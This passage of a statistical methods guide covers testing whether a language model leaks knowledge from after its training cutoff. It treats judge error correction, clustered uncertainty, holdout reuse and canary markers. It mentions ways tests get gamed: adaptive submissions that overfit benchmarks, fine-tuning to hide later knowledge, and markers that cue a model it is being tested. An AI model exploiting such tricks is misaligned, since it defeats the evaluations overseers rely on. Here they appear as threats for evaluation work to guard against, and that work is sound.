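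Suppose the judge flags 6% of answers and has a sensitivity $q_1$ of 90% and a specificity $q_0$ of 97%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978. With $p$ as the flagged share, the corrected leakage rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.06 + 0.97 - 1}{0.97 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.87} \approx 3.4\%.$$

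Out of 1,000 answers, about 34 leak, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also wrongly flags 29 of the 966 clean answers, so almost half of its 60 flags are false. If it had flagged only 2% of answers, the formula would give −1.1%. The developer should report that as zero, with an upper limit, because false alarms alone could explain all the flags.

The corrected rate has added uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this, and a rule for dividing the human labels between leaks and clean answers. When leaks are rare, specificity matters most, and in this example the rule assigns almost nine labels to clean answers for every one it assigns to leaks. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, 200 labels divided this way would leave a margin of error of about ±2.8 percentage points, compared with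 ±3.7 for an equal split.

Having people label 200 randomly chosen answers, without the judge, would give a slightly smaller margin of error, about ±2.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50%, and a good cutoff model's rate should be far lower. It would be more practical to use the 200 labels to check all 60 answers the judge flagged and a random 140 of the 940 it passed. In the example, this would confirm 31 leaks, or 3.1% of the 1,000 answers. If the 140 contained no missed leaks, the total leak rate for these 1,000 answers would be at most about 5.1%, with 95% confidence.

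The judge's error rates can also differ between the models it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the formula. A value of zero means the verdicts carry no information. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this measure was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

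Cutoff training could easily cause this problem. Suppose that after training, a model's answers contain hints such as "under its new owner" instead of Musk's name, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. If the true leakage rate stays at 10%, the share of flagged answers still falls from 11.7% to 8.7%. The developer therefore needs separate sets of human-labelled answers from before and after training.

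### How much are 1,000 answers worth?

Five wordings of a question about the Twitter purchase are not five independent tests, because a model that leaks on one will probably leak on others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that standard errors are wrong if they ignore such groups. The usual correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also describes:

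$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per event and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same event. With 200 events, five wordings per event and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 333 independent ones. At a leakage rate of 10%, the margin of error is ±3.2 percentage points, instead of the ±1.9 expected if all 1,000 answers were independent.

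Adding more wordings per event soon stops helping. Fifteen wordings per event would give 3,000 answers, equivalent to 375 independent answers, and no number of wordings could raise that equivalent above 400. Doubling the number of events to 400, with five wordings each, would give the equivalent of 667.

The developer doesn't have to guess the correlation. A method called the bootstrap takes it into account automatically, provided that it resamples whole events:

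1. Draw 200 events at random from the bank's 200, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the answers about each event that was drawn, and calculate the leakage rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Linked events in the bank, such as Twitter's sale and its layoffs, should be drawn as one group. Drawing by group can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, so an interval for one of five subjects with 40 events each needs caution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly warns about standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

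The bootstrap also fails when the test finds no leaks. Every resample then has a rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But if the true rate were $r$, the chance of seeing no leaks in 200 independent events would be $(1-r)^{200}$, which is 5% when $r = 1 - 0.05^{1/200}$, or about 1.5%. A perfect result on 200 events therefore can't rule out a leakage rate of nearly 1.5%. Asking about each event in five wordings doesn't justify replacing 200 with 1,000 unless answers about the same event are independent.

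### Comparing models and formats

Two models being compared should answer questions about the same events, so that differences between events largely cancel out. Suppose a model leaks on 40 of 200 events before training and 28 afterwards, having stopped leaking on 18 events and started leaking on 6. Its leak rate has fallen by 6 percentage points, with a margin of ±4.7. If the two results came from different sets of 200 events, the margin would be ±7.3 and the fall could easily be due to chance. With two separate sets, each would need about 290 events to detect a fall from 30% to 20% four times out of five.

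Each format needs its own rate, as direct and indirect questions do, but separate rates make a false discovery more likely. With 15 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 54%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction to every comparison, including any that a user might not have reported. Holm's correction requires the smallest of 15 p-values to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until one fails.

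### How using the bank wears it out

Suppose the developer tries 20 training settings and keeps the one that leaks least on the bank. The bank's results have then influenced the model, even though none of its questions entered the training data. If every setting has a true leakage rate of 10% and the chance errors are independent, the winner will score about 6% on 200 events. Testing all the settings on the same events narrows this gap, because they share some of the error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same bias in a public ranking of chatbots, where a few companies could test many private versions and publish the best result.

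The solution is to make decisions using a development set and measure the result on a final set. The developer could take 50 of the 250 training events out of training and use them, with their own templates, to choose settings. The bank's 200 events then stay unused until the model is finished. Reading individual failures in the final set is particularly harmful because it can lead the developer to train for the bank. For example, a developer might see the model leak on the Twitter question and add training examples about company takeovers.

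#### Asking a hidden test only some questions

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, for consulting a hidden set repeatedly. It compares a result on the development set with the same result on the hidden set. If the two are close, it returns the development result, which reveals very little about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself noisy, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns no more results.

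For example, if leakage were 8% on the development events and 9% on the bank, the developer would probably see 8%. If it were 20% on the bank, the developer would see a figure near 20% and lose part of the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size. With 200 events, enough noise to protect the bank would probably also hide the differences the developer cares about. A strict limit, such as one run per finished model, is simpler.

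A hidden test can become less reliable even if nobody sees the questions, because each reported score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

Separate scores for each task reveal more about a benchmark's questions than a single overall score does. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question. They kept the rules that received favourable feedback and combined them by majority vote. When the feedback was a single overall score, shown only if a submission set a new record, the combined system ranked first on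 the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged across the benchmarks. This rose to 95.2% when the feedback gave a score for each task, shown for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task.

These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and ordinary development may do far less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of over 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. But their own result conflicts with the advice to report every format separately. The developer can avoid this conflict by seeing only a pass or fail while working on the model and publishing the separate rates when the work is finished.

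#### Secrecy and marker strings

Someone outside the training team should keep the bank, run it and log each use. If the tested model runs on a company's servers, the company also receives the questions, so the developer should check whether the company stores them or trains on them.

A marker, often called a canary, is a unique string of characters placed in a test's files. Companies can search their training data for the marker and remove the files that contain it. A model that reproduces the marker has probably been trained on those files. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that filtering works only if the people training the model know about the marker and cooperate. Filtering also fails if somebody copies the questions without the marker.

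*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, attaches a marker to every item in its private set. It searches models' outputs first for the exact string, ignoring case and spacing, then for near matches with a few characters changed. But it publishes the same marker with its public files, so a model that reproduces the marker may never have seen the private set. Separate markers for public and private files would avoid this doubt. The markers also shouldn't appear in the prompts, where they could become a cue that the model is being tested.

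#### When a test becomes training data

Liu and colleagues published the *ExAnte* data in full but suggested using it "mainly for testing purposes", because somebody could fine-tune a model on it to hide the model's use of later knowledge. Ding and colleagues, who wanted to reduce leakage, then built their training, validation and test sets from two of its four tasks. This was a reasonable use of scarce data, and the advice was only a suggestion, but *ExAnte* as a whole is no longer held out for the models they trained. Anyone who tests those models on it would first have to remove every event used in training or validation.

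#### Replacing events

New events can replace those that have become public or influenced training. ForecastBench, the source of the 827 later questions used by Zhang and colleagues, samples a new set of questions every two weeks. A leakage bank can't use news that is missing from the model's training data, but the developer can keep a reserve of unused events from the period the data covers and add later ones when a new model has a later training cutoff.

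Replacing a quarter of the bank at a time makes results easier to compare. The developer should run the old and new events on the same unchanged model. If the model leaks on 10% of the old events and 14% of the new ones, the new events may be harder, or repeated use may have made the old ones worse at detecting leaks. Testing a model trained before anyone had used the bank helps distinguish these explanations, because that use can't have affected its results.

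### What a report should disclose

- **Model:** its exact version, stated training cutoff and randomness setting, and whether it could search the web or reason before answering.
- **Cutoff:** the imposed date, the exact instruction and its position, and whether the model may use later information from the prompt.
- **Events:** how many there are, how the developer chose and grouped them, and how many passed the memorisation check.
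- **Overlap:** what the probes share with the training examples, from events to writers, and what the audit removed or missed.
- **Questions:** the number of wordings, formats and turns, and how many times the model answered each prompt.
- **Scoring:** the rules for borderline answers, the tolerance for numbers and the method of splitting long answers into claims.
- **Results:** leakage in each format, with an interval based on events, alongside usefulness and over-refusal.
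- **Comparison groups:** results for the invented-fact controls and for any memory-free or earlier model.
- **Judge:** its version and instructions, the number of human labels, its sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the rates before and after correction.
- **Comparisons:** every one that the developer made, including those that found no difference.
- **Past use:** how often anyone has run the bank, who has seen the questions or scores, and which decisions the results influenced.
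- **Version:** which events are new, retired or public, and when they changed.
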